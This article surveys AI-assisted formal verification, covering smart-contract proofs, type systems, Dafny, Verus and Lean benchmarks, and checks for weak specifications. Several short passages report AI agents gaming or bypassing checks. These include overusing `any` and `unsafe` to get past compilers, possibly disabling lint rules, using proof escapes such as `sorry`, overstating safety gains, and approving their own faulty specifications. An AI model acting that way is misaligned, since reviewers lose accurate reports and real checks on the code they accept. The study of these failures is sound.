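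Proving such properties of the real contract is harder. For the 2022 proofs, Certora had replaced some of the pool's arithmetic with simpler functions, which can hide small rounding errors, so even the right property might have passed. Version 3 of Balancer explicitly sets the direction of every rounding, and the attack didn't affect it. Its full code was still too complex for the prover, so Certora checked the round-trip property on a simplified pool and added tests. Certora cautions that this doesn't rule out every exploit.

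Even in hindsight, the property that would have prevented an attack can be hard to write. For *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (2026), researchers tried to write conditions that would have stopped past thefts from smart contracts. They succeeded for 28 attacks and failed for 25, and attributed the failures to limited time and limited knowledge of the contracts. The researchers already knew what each attacker had done, but a developer has to think of the property before anyone attacks.

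### Models that write specifications

Language models might help by proposing properties that people overlook. Fu, Xu and Kim (2025) tried this in *Agentic Specification Generator for Move Programs* for Move, a smart-contract language with its own specification language and prover. Move developers often write the code first and the specification later, if they have time.

The MSG system reads a finished function and writes a specification for it. It uses separate model calls to determine when the function should abort, which stored data it may change, how its results relate to its inputs, and any loop invariants. The Move Prover then checks the code against the draft specification. If the check fails, the model receives the error message or counterexample and tries again, for up to five rounds.

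Using OpenAI's o3-mini, MSG produced specifications that the prover accepted for 300 of 357 functions in the core libraries of Aptos, a blockchain that uses Move. Without the prover's feedback, the number fell to 253. Experts had already specified many of these functions, and MSG's specifications covered 82% of the experts' clauses. They also included 291 clauses that the experts had not written.

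These figures show that a model can describe code accurately and in detail, but not that the code does what anyone wanted. MSG takes the specification from the code, so if the code is wrong, the specification can be wrong in the same way. Given Balancer's rounding function, such a system could reasonably produce a clause saying that the result is the product rounded down, and the prover would verify it. To recognize the error, a reader would have to know that the pool should have rounded up, but the error might be easier to notice in a one-line clause than in the code. Checking the code against the clause would also catch any later edit that changed the rounding.

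### Guards that run with the contract

In *FLAMES*, Eshghie, Morello and colleagues (2025) also use a model to write what they call invariants, but these are guards inside the contract that revert the transaction if a condition is false. A guard needs no prover, and it gives no assurance about the contract beyond the condition it tests.

A one-line guard against overflow would have reverted the transaction used in a 2018 theft from the BeautyChain token. One of the token's functions paid the same amount to several recipients. It multiplied the amount by the number of recipients and checked that the sender's balance covered the total. The attacker named two recipients and an amount of 2²⁵⁵. The total, 2²⁵⁶, was one more than the largest number the contract could store, so it wrapped around to zero. The check passed, and each recipient received 2²⁵⁵ units.

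FLAMES trained Code Llama, an open model with seven billion parameters, to write such guards. The model was given real contracts with one guard removed from each and had to fill in the missing guard. On 5,000 difficult examples, 96.7% of the contracts compiled with the model's guard in place, but only 44.5% of the guards were identical or logically equivalent to the developer's. In one contract, the developer had capped the combined fees at 25, but the model set the cap at 50.

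The researchers then added guards to 108 contracts with known vulnerabilities, without telling the model what was wrong. The best versions stopped 22 of the exploits while the contracts still passed their normal tests. The guards interfered with normal use in about a third of trials with the model trained on the most data.

Other guards were harmless but useless. One contract sent customers their money before reducing their balances, so a malicious recipient could call it again and withdraw the same money twice. FLAMES added checks that the withdrawal was more than zero and that the remaining balance was above a minimum. These checks are sensible, but the attack passes both. A newer model would probably write better guards, but it too may not be able to tell from the code alone which condition matters.

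### A model's opinion in place of a proof

Some researchers have asked a model directly whether a property holds, instead of using a prover. In *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity*, Bartoletti, Lipparini and Pompianu (2025) gave GPT-5 a contract and a plain-English description of a property, and asked for a verdict, an explanation and, if the property failed, a counterexample. The 667 tasks covered five kinds of contract, including a simple bank and a lending service, and the researchers had introduced errors into some versions.

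GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 92% of the tasks, compared with 63% for GPT-4. The researchers could express 494 of the tasks in Certora's language, and on those GPT-5 beat the prover:

| | Correct verdicts | False properties accepted | True properties rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 24 | 18 |
| Certora Prover | 77% | 58 | 56 |

The prover's 58 wrong acceptances mean it was not sound for these tasks. Solidity is complicated, and the prover simplifies some of its behavior. For example, it accepted the false property that a withdrawal from the bank never changes anyone else's balance. The withdrawal function only updates the caller's balance, but the caller can itself be a contract, and receiving the money can trigger its code. That code can pass the money to a second contract, which deposits it in the bank before the withdrawal has finished. GPT-5 described this attack.

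The comparison is slightly biased against the prover, because the researchers designed some tasks around unusual features of Solidity. Still, proofs from a tool that makes simplifications can be wrong more often than a good model's judgments.

A model's verdict is still an opinion. At 92% accuracy, about eight in every hundred verdicts are wrong, with nothing to show which ones. The prover's mistakes come from specific simplifications, which its makers can document or remove. GPT-5's mistakes were less regular, since it often handled a feature of Solidity correctly in one task and wrongly in another. Average accuracy is a poor measure of safety when a contract holds money, because an attacker can search for a property on which the verdict was wrong.

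GPT-5 proved especially useful for checking what a proof meant. Bartoletti and colleagues gave it the properties from two of Certora's published audits, of the Safe wallet and the InfiniFi deposit service. In 12 cases, GPT-5 and the prover disagreed because the English description in the audit didn't match the formal rule. For example, one description required a number to be strictly greater than another, while the rule also allowed them to be equal. In six more cases, Certora had analyzed a modified contract with one risky feature disabled, which the report didn't mention. Most people who rely on an audit read only the English, so they would never see these specification gaps.

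GPT-5 also missed three violations in those audits. One of them involved rounding.

### Evidence that anyone can check

A counterexample from a model is more useful if a computer can run it. In May 2026, Bartoletti and Lipparini presented Neuroforger, which asks GPT-5 for an attack it can run. A person writes the property as a test with blanks for details such as the attacker's contracts, the calls they make and the amounts. The model fills in the blanks, and a testing tool runs the result on a simulated blockchain. If the test passes, the attack works and the property is false. If it fails, Neuroforger gives the model the reason, and the model can try again.

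For the bank, GPT-5 wrote two contracts. The first deposits one ether, Ethereum's currency, and then withdraws it. As soon as the ether arrives, the first contract forwards it to the second, which deposits it in the bank. The test confirms that the second contract's balance changed during the first one's withdrawal. Anyone can run the test without having to trust the model or follow its reasoning.

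Bartoletti and Lipparini tried Neuroforger on 109 tasks, all based on versions of the small bank contract. It found working attacks for 48 of the 52 false properties and raised no false alarms on the 57 true ones. The prototype still needs a person to check that the model has filled each blank with the right kind of value. Otherwise the model could change the test itself by putting an extra function call where a number belongs. The model never did this in the experiments.

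If Neuroforger finds no attack, it returns "true?", with a question mark because the result is not a proof. Four of its 61 "true?" results were wrong.

Auditors can also split the search for an attack between a model and a solver. *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) describes an AI auditor called Heimdallr, which its developers ran on Balancer's code as it stood before the theft. The model flagged the rounding in the scaling function but had difficulty with the arithmetic. The SMT solver Z3 then proved that repeated swaps of only 8 or 9 units would cause a significant error. The test took place after the attack, and the model's prompt covered rounding in integer division, so it's unclear whether Heimdallr would have found the fault in 2021.

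To show that a property is true, a model has to supply a machine-checkable proof. *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens* describes using AI agents to write such proofs about bytecode, the low-level code that Ethereum runs. Such proofs remove the need to trust Certora's solver or its translation of the bytecode. The paper also cites a project in which AI agents helped write 39,000 lines of Lean in about 27 working days. The resulting proof is about Move's borrow checker, which controls how different parts of a program can use the same data.

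## Type systems and program verifiers: from cheap guarantees to full proofs

Many programmers already use a type checker, a simple kind of verifier, dozens of times a day. It examines a program before it runs and rules out certain mistakes, such as multiplying a name by a date, for every input. It is fast and automatic, but it proves little. A verifier such as Dafny can prove that a program returns exactly the right result, but someone has to define that result precisely and often supply part of the reasoning. There are several steps between these two.

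### One search function, four levels of checking

Take a function that searches a list `a` for a value `x` and returns the position of the first match, counting from 0. If there is no match, it returns the length of the list. In TypeScript, which adds types to JavaScript, it looks like this:

```
function find(a: number[], x: number): number {
  let i = 0;
  while (i < a.length && a[i] !== x) i++;
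  return i;
}
```

The types in the first line are a small specification, and they are all the author has to add. They require the function to take a list of numbers and a number, and to return a number. The checker rejects a version that returns the text "none" and any call that passes a name in place of the list, but it accepts a version that always returns 0. TypeScript's checker is also not sound, because its designers left gaps for convenience. For example, by default it treats `a[10]` as a number even if the list has three items and the running program gets `undefined`.

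Rust adds a guarantee about memory:

```
fn find(a: &[i32], x: i32) -> usize {
    let mut i = 0;
    while i < a.len() && a[i] != x { i += 1; }
    i
}
```

Every value in Rust has one owner, and Rust frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value, which is what the `&` means here. At any moment, Rust allows either several borrowers that only read or a single one that can write, so nothing can change or free the list while `find` is reading it. The compiler proves this before the program runs. It can't always determine whether a position lies within the list, so it adds a run-time check that stops the program before it reads memory outside the list. In harder cases, the programmer must state how long a borrowed value has to last, or restructure the code until the compiler accepts it. None of these checks cover whether `find` returns the right answer,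 so Rust still accepts the version that always returns 0.

A refinement type attaches a condition to an ordinary type. In simplified notation, the function's result could have the type `{ i: usize | i <= a.len() }`, meaning a whole number no greater than the length of the list. An SMT solver checks that every possible result meets the condition. If a caller then tests that the result isn't equal to the length, the solver can prove that `a[i]` is in range, so the program no longer needs a bounds check at run time. The author writes the condition and sometimes a few facts to help the solver. The faulty version passes again, because 0 is never greater than the length of a list.

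A contract can fix the result itself. It consists of preconditions, which must be true when someone calls the function, and postconditions, which the function guarantees when it returns. Dafny marks them with `requires` and `ensures`:

```
method Find(a: seq<int>, x: int) returns (i: int)
  ensures 0 <= i <= |a|
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> a[j] != x
  ensures i < |a| ==> a[i] == x
{
  i := 0;
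  while i < |a| && a[i] != x
    invariant 0 <= i <= |a|
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> a[j] != x
    decreases |a| - i
  { i := i + 1; }
}
```

Here `|a|` is the length of the list and `==>` means "implies". This search works on any list, so it needs no precondition. The three postconditions leave only one possible result. If the first match is at position *k*, the result can't be greater than *k*, because the second postcondition rules out a match before the result. It can't be less than *k*, because the third would then require a match before *k*. If there is no match, the third excludes every result below the length and the first excludes every result above it.

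The two loop invariants are that `i` never passes the end of the list and that no item examined so far equals `x`. When the loop ends, either `i` has reached the list's length or `a[i]` equals `x`, which together with the invariants implies all three postconditions. The `decreases` line gives a quantity that shrinks on every pass and can't fall below zero, so the loop must end.

Four faulty versions of the function show where each level catches a mistake:

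| Fault | TypeScript | Rust | Refinement type | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns "none" if there is no match | rejected | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| Loop runs one step too far | accepted | accepted, but can stop at run time | rejected | rejected |
| Always returns 0 | accepted | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| Returns the last match, not the first | accepted | accepted | accepted | rejected |

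Even the contract doesn't mention speed, so a version that scans the list a thousand times would pass.

### Generating only code that type-checks

A type checker usually examines a program after it is written. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, ran the check while a language model was generating the code. A language model produces text in short pieces called tokens, choosing each one according to probabilities it calculates for its whole vocabulary. In type-constrained generation, a checker examines each chosen token and discards it if no continuation could turn the text so far into a well-typed program. The model then chooses again.

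An ordinary type checker can't do this job because it would reject almost any unfinished program. Suppose the model has written `return a` in the search function. The function must return a number and `a` is a list, but the model could still continue the line as `return a.length`. The constraining checker therefore searches for a chain of operations that leads from the current expression's type to the required type. In one of Mündler and colleagues' examples, CodeLlama 34B passed a number called `num` to a function that accepts only text. The checker rejected the comma that followed `num` but found that `num.toString()` would produce text, and the model completed the program that way.

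The researchers built the checker for part of TypeScript and tried it with six open models of 2 to 34 billion parameters. On average, only 6% of the models' compilation errors were syntax errors, and the rest were type errors. When the models wrote short programs from descriptions, the constraint reduced the number that failed to compile by 75% on the HumanEval problems and by 56% on the MBPP problems. The share of programs that passed their tests improved much less, by an average of 3.5% in relative terms. For example, it rose from 79.6% to 81.8% for Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval. Generation took 39% longer on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP.

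These results depend on the researchers' choice to use the constraint only to regenerate programs that had failed to compile without it. They kept the programs that did compile. A program that doesn't compile can't pass any tests, so a second attempt couldn't make the test results worse.

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) applied the same checker to every program, and the benefit of the constraint disappeared. At the least random setting, 82.3% of Qwen2.5 32B's HumanEval programs passed the tests without the constraint and 72.3% passed with it. None of the six models did significantly better with the constraint at any setting.

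The checker rejected some good code because it doesn't support some common features of TypeScript, such as calling a function defined further down the file. In one task, a natural solution calls `isPalindrome` and defines it afterwards. The checker blocked that name after its first two letters, so the model completed it as `isNaN`, a built-in function with an unrelated purpose, and produced a program that compiled but was wrong. Of 4,231 programs by Gemma 2 2B that TypeScript's own compiler accepted, the checker rejected 982.

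A false alarm from a verifier wastes time when the code is already finished, but during generation it also changes everything the model writes next. Biagiola and colleagues confirmed that false alarms were the problem by testing TOML, a configuration format simple enough for a complete checker. Constraining generation with that checker improved results by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter model.

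Later systems can enforce other properties. *ChopChop* (2025) lets users program the constraint, for example to restrict a model to programs equivalent to a given one. *AGDecode* (2026) is meant to let a model divide by a number only where the checker can establish that the number isn't zero, the kind of condition a refinement type expresses. All these methods need access to the model's probabilities for the next token. Mündler and colleagues noted in 2025 that commercial services didn't offer this in full, so a customer can't simply add such a checker to a model used through one of those services.

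### Escape hatches

Most typed languages let an author switch the checks off. In TypeScript, the type `any` does this. If the search function declared its list as `a: any`, a caller could pass a date, and the compiler would not report an error. Anything the program reads from `a`, such as `a.length`, would also have type `any`, so the compiler would not check how it is used either.

In *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026) compared how often AI agents and people use `any`. They studied 545 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from agents and 269 from people, all involving types in TypeScript. Agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per pull request, compared with 0.24 times for people. Agents also made more use of two other ways to bypass type checks, which assert that a value has a certain type or isn't missing. The results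 varied by product. GitHub Copilot removed more uses of `any` than it added, while Cursor added about two and a half for every one it removed.

The ninefold difference may overstate the problem. The counts are per pull request, not per line, and agents used more of every type feature, safe or unsafe, so their changes may have been larger. The agents also date from 2025.

Lee and colleagues report that projects accepted 45.8% of pull requests from agents and 25.3% of those from people, and suggest that reviewers may be letting type problems through. But reviewers rejected 42.6% of the agents' pull requests and only 2.6% of the people's, so most of the people's had received no decision. Among pull requests with a decision, reviewers accepted about 52% of the agents' and 91% of the people's, which is evidence against that suggestion.

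Rust's `unsafe` keyword permits operations that the compiler does not check for safety. Inside an unsafe block, the search function could read an item without checking that its position is in range, and a mistake in the loop would then return data from outside the list. Some programs need such blocks, for example to call libraries written in C. *AdaTrans* (2026), which presents a system for translating C into Rust, reports that models also use unsafe blocks as a shortcut when the compiler rejects their code for breaking the borrowing rules.

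The amount of unsafe code depends heavily on the model and the method. *LLM4C2Rust* (2026) counted unsafe lines in translations of standard command-line programs. When GPT-4-Turbo could consult reference material, its translation of `split` fell from 114 unsafe lines to 1, and `cat` from 35 to 1. OpenAI's o3-mini was less reliable, and its estimates of how much it had improved safety often differed widely from the compiler's results.

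Projects can forbid these escape hatches automatically. The line `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` makes Rust's compiler reject every unsafe block in a package, and code further down can't override it the way it can override the weaker `deny`. In TypeScript, the `noImplicitAny` setting catches types that default to `any` because the author left them out, and a separate style checker can ban explicit uses of `any`. Authors who don't know a value's type in advance can use `unknown`, which forces them to test the value before using it. These rules work only if an agent can't edit the settings or add a comment that turns a rule off.

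A project that needs unsafe code can confine it to a small package with a safe interface, so people know where to look. The ban covers only the project's own code, but cargo-geiger, one of the tools cited in *Crustify* (2026), also finds unsafe code in the packages a project depends on. AI can help inspect unsafe code. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026), agents looked for ways that supposedly safe Rust wrappers around C and C++ could break memory safety. Almost everything they reported was a real fault, but repeated audits found different faults, so a clean report doesn't prove a wrapper is safe.

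### What types take out of review

If Rust's escape hatches, such as `unsafe`, are disabled, a reviewer can stop looking for several kinds of mistake. The compiler rejects code that passes a list to a function that takes a number, reads memory after the program has freed it, or lets two threads change the same value at once. This matters more when a model writes the code, because a large change may contain hundreds of calls that the reviewer would otherwise have to trace. GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages* (2025) argues that types help AI fit new code into an existing project without breaking the project's assumptions.

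Type checking can't establish that a function does the right job, because functions that do very different jobs can have the same type. Suppose someone asks for the position of the first match and the model writes a function that counts the matches. Both functions take a list and a number and return a number. The count never exceeds the list's length, so the function even satisfies a refinement type with that bound. Catching the mistake requires a specification that describes the result, or a person who knows what the function is for.

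In Biagiola and colleagues' figures, 98.1% of the HumanEval programs that Qwen2.5 32B generated without any constraint compiled, but 82.3% passed their tests, so about 16 in every 100 were well typed and wrong. For Gemma 2 2B, 91.8% compiled and 35.7% passed. Type checking has a similar limit with code written by people. *Do Developers Read Type Information?* (2026) cites a comparison in which TypeScript projects were easier to understand than JavaScript projects but not significantly less prone to bugs.

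### Who writes the proof

Binary search is a faster search, but it needs a precondition. It looks at the middle item of a sorted list, discards the half that can't contain the value, and repeats. It can miss a value if the list isn't sorted, so its contract needs a `requires` clause stating that the list is sorted. The verifier then checks that every call in the verified code meets this condition. It doesn't check calls from unverified code, and if one of those passes an unsorted list, the contract guarantees nothing about the result.

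Binary search also shows a difference between Dafny and Verus, which adds contracts to Rust. To find the middle, a program may add the lowest and highest positions and divide by two. Dafny's integers can be any size, so the addition is always correct. Rust's integers have a maximum, so Verus requires a proof that the sum does not exceed it.

Dafny and Verus pass their proof obligations to an SMT solver. If the solver fails, the author adds invariants or intermediate facts until it succeeds. In Lean, the author can write any mathematical proof, but has to supply more of the steps. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, describes this as a trade-off between automation and expressive power.

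Some tools combine the two approaches. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) uses Velvet, a verifier built inside Lean. One example program checks whether a number *n* is prime by trying possible divisors up to its square root. Velvet generates 15 proof obligations, and automatic tools prove 14 of them. The last is to show that the program can stop at the square root, because any *n* greater than 1 with no divisor between 2 and its square root is prime. The proof is short, since two factors that both exceeded the square root would have a product greater than *n*, but a person or an AI prover has to write it in Lean.

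This work used to take a lot of labor. Tan gives a typical ratio of 3 to 10 lines of proof per line of code. Writing specifications takes time too. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of about 220 hours for two computer scientists to specify 50 entry-level programs, or more than four hours per program.

### The vericoding benchmark and later results

In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues measured how much of the work AI could take over. They use the term vericoding for a task in which a model receives a formal specification and writes both the program and its proof. In one task, the program must add two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The precondition is that each list contains only zeros and ones, and the postcondition is that the result equals the sum of the two inputs when all three are read as numbers. The model has to write the steps for carrying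 digits and prove that they are correct.

Nine models attempted more than 2,000 tasks in each language. They usually had five attempts per task and saw the verifier's error messages after each one:

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.2% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

In a hand-checked sample of solved tasks, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications poorly translated from other languages. Tools such as *DafnyCert* (2026) now try to detect weak specifications.

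Bursuc and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences between languages. Verus is newer than Dafny, so models were trained on fewer examples of it, and it requires proofs that numbers stay within machine limits. The Lean code they were trained on was mainly mathematics. A person writing a Lean proof also sees what remains to be proved after every step, whereas the models received feedback only five times.

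The low score for Lean probably came largely from the way the benchmark ran the models, and the lack of feedback seems to have mattered a great deal. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) tested newer models on 423 of the Lean specifications. Under the original procedure, and without extended reasoning, closed models from US companies did about as well as their predecessors. But GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% when it worked as an agent with up to 50 model calls and a tool for searching Lean's mathematical library.

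Repeated feedback helps in Dafny too. *AxDafny* (2026) used DafnyBench, a set of 782 existing programs whose proof hints the model must restore. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 54.6% in one try and 88.9% with up to 15 rounds of feedback, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 92.7%. The top result is only a small advance on the 89% that Bursuc and colleagues had already recorded for Claude Opus 4.1.

*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that agents without specialized tools solved 93 to 100 of 100 Lean tasks about software. Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 at its highest effort setting.

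Scores like these depend on strict rules because verifiers, too, have ways to bypass a proof. Lean accepts `sorry` in place of a missing proof, with a warning, and Dafny and Verus let an author assume something false, from which anything follows. Bursuc and colleagues rejected answers that used these devices. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) also checks that the model hasn't altered the statement or added an axiom. Such rules matter even more in training because a model can learn to obtain a favorable verdict by other means, as Ma and colleagues warn.

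Most of these tasks involve a single function. *Vero* (2026) tests whether agents can build whole verified repositories, and counts a repository as solved only if the agent proves every specification. A partial score would be misleading, because the code may violate any specification left unproved. Tan's test on a real cryptographic library, parts of which the messaging app Signal uses, gave weak results in May 2026.

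Agents can also improve existing code without a new specification, because the old function can serve as the specification, just as an old access policy can. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), agents rewrote functions in Lean to make them faster and proved each new version equivalent to the old. They produced 92 rewrites across 17 repositories, with a median speedup of 1.4 times. Any mistakes in the old functions remain, but a reviewer doesn't have to look for new ones in the results.

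When no old version exists, someone has to write the specification, and models are worse at this than at writing the code. *VeriContest* (2026) tested models on writing a specification from the English description of a competitive-programming problem, then the program in Rust, then the proof. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of problems, a correct specification for 57.2% and a proof for 13.8%. It produced all three for 6.8%.

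The proof score came from a procedure that gave less feedback than newer agents receive. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), agents running Claude Opus 5.5 get up to 40 rounds of checking and revision for each proof. Their proofs are in Lean, so anyone can check them again from the file alone, whereas a pass from Verus is a solver's result that nobody can re-check outside Verus. Extra rounds help less with the specification, because the verifier can't check whether it matches what the English description meant.

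## Testing whether a specification says enough

People usually notice that a specification is too strong when correct programs fail the check. A specification that is too weak causes no such failure, so they have to look for the weakness separately.

### Weak, vacuous and too strong

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that returns a shortest list from a collection. A model wrote a contract for it in Verus, a verifier for Rust. The contract requires the result to have the minimum length, but doesn't require it to belong to the collection. If the collection contains [1, 2] and [3], the contract accepts the right answer, [3], but also accepts [9]. The contract is therefore a weak specification, one that accepts programs that behave differently on the same valid input.

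A vacuous specification accepts every program, either because no input satisfies its precondition or because every output satisfies its postcondition. If a precondition requires a number to be above 10 and below 5, the verifier has no inputs to check and any program passes. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) mentions a verified smart contract at Notional Finance that had a double-spending vulnerability. Part of its specification was vacuous, so the proof passed, and people who inspected the contract missed the fault.

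Sorting gives a simple example of a specification that is too strong. The output should contain the same items as the input, in ascending order. If the specification requires the output to be in ascending order and also equal to the input, an unsorted list has no acceptable output, so no program can meet the specification.

A precondition that is too strong is harder to notice. Suppose the contract for a binary search requires every item in the list to be greater than the one before it. This excludes lists with repeated items, so a program that handles such lists wrongly still passes verification.

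### Vacuity checks

Wang and colleagues test for vacuity by having Verus try to prove that the precondition is false for every input, or that the postcondition is true for every output. If either proof succeeds, the specification is vacuous. This check flagged only 104 of 7,081 AI-written contracts that had already passed verification. The shortest-list contract would pass the check because it rejects some outputs, such as [9, 9].

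Goldweber and colleagues built a simpler check that doesn't call a verifier. It looks at which inputs and outputs the postconditions mention, and gives its most serious warning if they mention no inputs or no outputs. A sorting contract that requires only ascending order would trigger this warning because it doesn't mention the original list, so a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy the contract.

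They applied this check and two other methods to six already verified open-source systems and found ten specification bugs, at least one in each system. The simple check led to five of them. Two were in a verified version of AWS's encryption library, where the contracts for encryption and decryption left part of the output unconstrained. A program that returned a single zero byte for every message would have passed verification. The library's code appeared correct, but a later edit could have broken it without causing the proof to fail.

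Only one of the five bugs triggered the most serious warning. For the other four, the tool reported that the contract constrained only part of the output, and the researchers took up to an hour to confirm each bug. If a contract mentions both inputs and outputs, as the shortest-list contract does, the tool can't judge whether it relates them correctly.

### Examples of right and wrong behavior

A tester can also check that a specification accepts examples of correct output and rejects examples of wrong output. The wrong outputs have to be well chosen. For the shortest-list function, even the faulty contract rejects the wrong answer [1, 2], because it is too long. Only an output with the right length and the wrong content, such as [9], exposes the missing clause.

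Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, found many such outputs on Codeforces, a programming contest site where competitors can "hack" a rival's program by submitting an input that makes it fail. Hacks that break the contest's rules provide invalid inputs, which the precondition should reject, and successful hacks provide wrong outputs from real programs, which the postcondition should reject. They collected an average of 21 invalid inputs and 55 wrong outputs for each of 581 problems, along with about 80 valid inputs and 78 correct outputs. Verus specifications are logical formulas that don't normally run, so the researchers extended Verus to turn them into Rust code that can run on each example.

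AI agents then wrote a specification for each problem from its English description. They could test their drafts on three examples, none of which involved an invalid input or a wrong output. The final tests covered both:

| Model | Accepted everything it should | Also rejected everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

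Newer models would probably score higher. But about a quarter of the GPT-5.3-Codex specifications that accepted every correct example also accepted at least one incorrect one. Tests made only of correct examples would have missed these faults. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong, so asking a model for its opinion was no substitute for running the examples.

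Misunderstanding the problem did not explain every wrong specification. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that had one correct output for each input and for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification. The model could write a working Python program for 153 of them.

A finite set of examples always leaves gaps. Wang and colleagues measured the gaps in their own set by altering contracts in known ways and running the examples on the results. The examples detected 82% of 943 alterations. One of the missed alterations deleted a requirement that a number N be positive, so the contract now admitted N = 0. Every invalid input in the set also broke another requirement, that N equal the length of a list, so the altered contract still rejected them all.

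A computer can also generate the wrong outputs used to test a specification. Feng and colleagues start from an input with a known answer, then try random values and small changes to that answer, looking for a second output that the specification accepts. One of their tasks is to decide whether a list is a rotated sorted list. A draft postcondition said that if the result is true, the list has this property. For [1, 2, 3] the answer should be true, but the search found that the draft also accepts false, because it sets no condition for when the result is false. A program that always returns false would therefore pass. The corrected postcondition says that the result is true if and only if the list has the property.

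They ran the same search on the reference specifications of two published benchmarks, VERINA and CLEVER. In VERINA, it found 13 faults in nine minutes, and a slower comparison with an AI prover found three more. In total, they reported 16 faults in VERINA's 189 specifications and 18 in CLEVER's 161.

Another option is to state an example as a small theorem, which can cover a whole range of values, and have the verifier prove it. Goldweber and colleagues used this method on QBFT, a protocol that lets a group of computers agree on each new block of a blockchain even if some of them are malicious. Its specification includes a model of what an attacker can do. The researchers expected an attacker to be able to copy signatures out of any message it received, but the model allowed this for only some messages. The model also allowed an attacker to forge an honest computer's signature, which they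 had expected to be impossible.

The first mistake made the attacker too weak and the second made it too strong. They partly canceled out, and the proof for the whole system passed. When the researchers corrected only the first mistake, the proof failed, and they found a case that violated the protocol's main safety property.

### Changing the program or the specification

Another way to find a weak specification is to break the program on purpose and see whether the verifier rejects it. *DafnyCert* describes how Fonseca and colleagues did this by hand in 2017 with IronFleet, a verified distributed system. They disabled the code that stops the system from carrying out a repeated request twice, and the altered system still passed verification because its specification didn't require that protection.

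Mutation testing automates the idea by making many small changes to a program and running the verifier on each version. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) applied 40 types of change to 794 real-world Dafny programs. A manual review of some of the altered programs that passed verification found five weak specifications, or about one for every 241 lines of code.

The manual review is necessary because an altered program can pass for harmless reasons. Often the change doesn't affect the program's behavior, or affects it in a way that nobody minds. Suppose the shortest-list program scans the collection and keeps each list that is shorter than the best so far. Changing "shorter than" to "no longer than" makes the program return the last of several equally short lists instead of the first. The altered program would pass even if the contract required the result to belong to the collection.

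For this reason, the share of altered programs that the verifier rejects is a poor measure of a specification's quality. *DafnyCert* examined 324 methods whose specifications its tool had scored this way but could not classify with certainty. Of these specifications, 72 allowed only one output for each input, yet the verifier had accepted at least one altered program for 61 of those 72.

Goldweber and colleagues changed the specification instead. Their tool makes small edits to it, discards any that leave it equivalent or weaker, and checks whether the original program still passes. If it does, the program does something that the original specification doesn't require, and a developer can decide whether to require it. They found the last two of their ten bugs this way. One was in daisy-nfsd, a verified file server whose specification would have accepted a server that always returns an error.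 They started with no knowledge of the code and found the bug in one to two hours.

### Comparing with a reference

If a trusted specification already exists, the verifier can compare a new one with it for every input. Wang and colleagues use Verus to try to prove that each precondition implies the other and that each postcondition implies the other. If all four proofs succeed, the specifications are equivalent. For the shortest-list contract, three succeed. The fourth, that the new postcondition implies the reference postcondition, fails because the new contract accepts the output [9] and the reference does not.

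In October 2026, they reported results from combining this comparison with the vacuity check and a set of examples. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, wrote contracts and proofs for 762 existing Rust functions, producing 13,716 artifacts. Verus accepted about half. Of the 7,081 accepted artifacts that the researchers could evaluate, only 42.3% passed all three further checks.

A failed example or a proof of vacuity confirmed the error in 45% of the flagged artifacts. The other 55% failed only the comparison with the reference. Verus didn't find a proof that the two specifications were equivalent, but they still could be. Measured against the references, then, between a quarter and a little over half of the accepted contracts were faulty.

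A verifier's acceptance rate is also a poor way to compare models. Verus accepted DeepSeek-Reasoner's work 24 percentage points more often than Llama's, but the two models' contracts matched the references about equally often.

The references were not always right either. Wang and colleagues selected 61 of the 762 for review based on warning signs, such as several models agreeing on a stronger contract, and the reviewers identified 36 candidate defects. The count doesn't estimate defects across the whole set, because the researchers chose references that looked suspicious. The reviewers also compared each reference with its program, not with the original task, so some of the 36 may be intentional.

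One reference, for a function that finds the smallest item in an array, had the same fault as the shortest-list contract. It didn't require the result to be in the array. All 11 accepted contracts that the models had written for this function included the requirement, and the comparison had flagged every one. After the researchers repaired the reference, Verus proved ten of the contracts equivalent to it. The eleventh failed only because the comparison doesn't assume the array isn't empty.

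### Proving that only one output is allowed

A verifier can check whether a specification allows only one output for each input, even without a reference. In *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2025), Dafny tries to prove that any value satisfying the specification equals the program's result. In the paper's example, a function should return the larger of two numbers, *a* and *b*, but its specification requires only that the result be at least *a*. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 5, the specification allows 3 as well as 5, so the proof fails.

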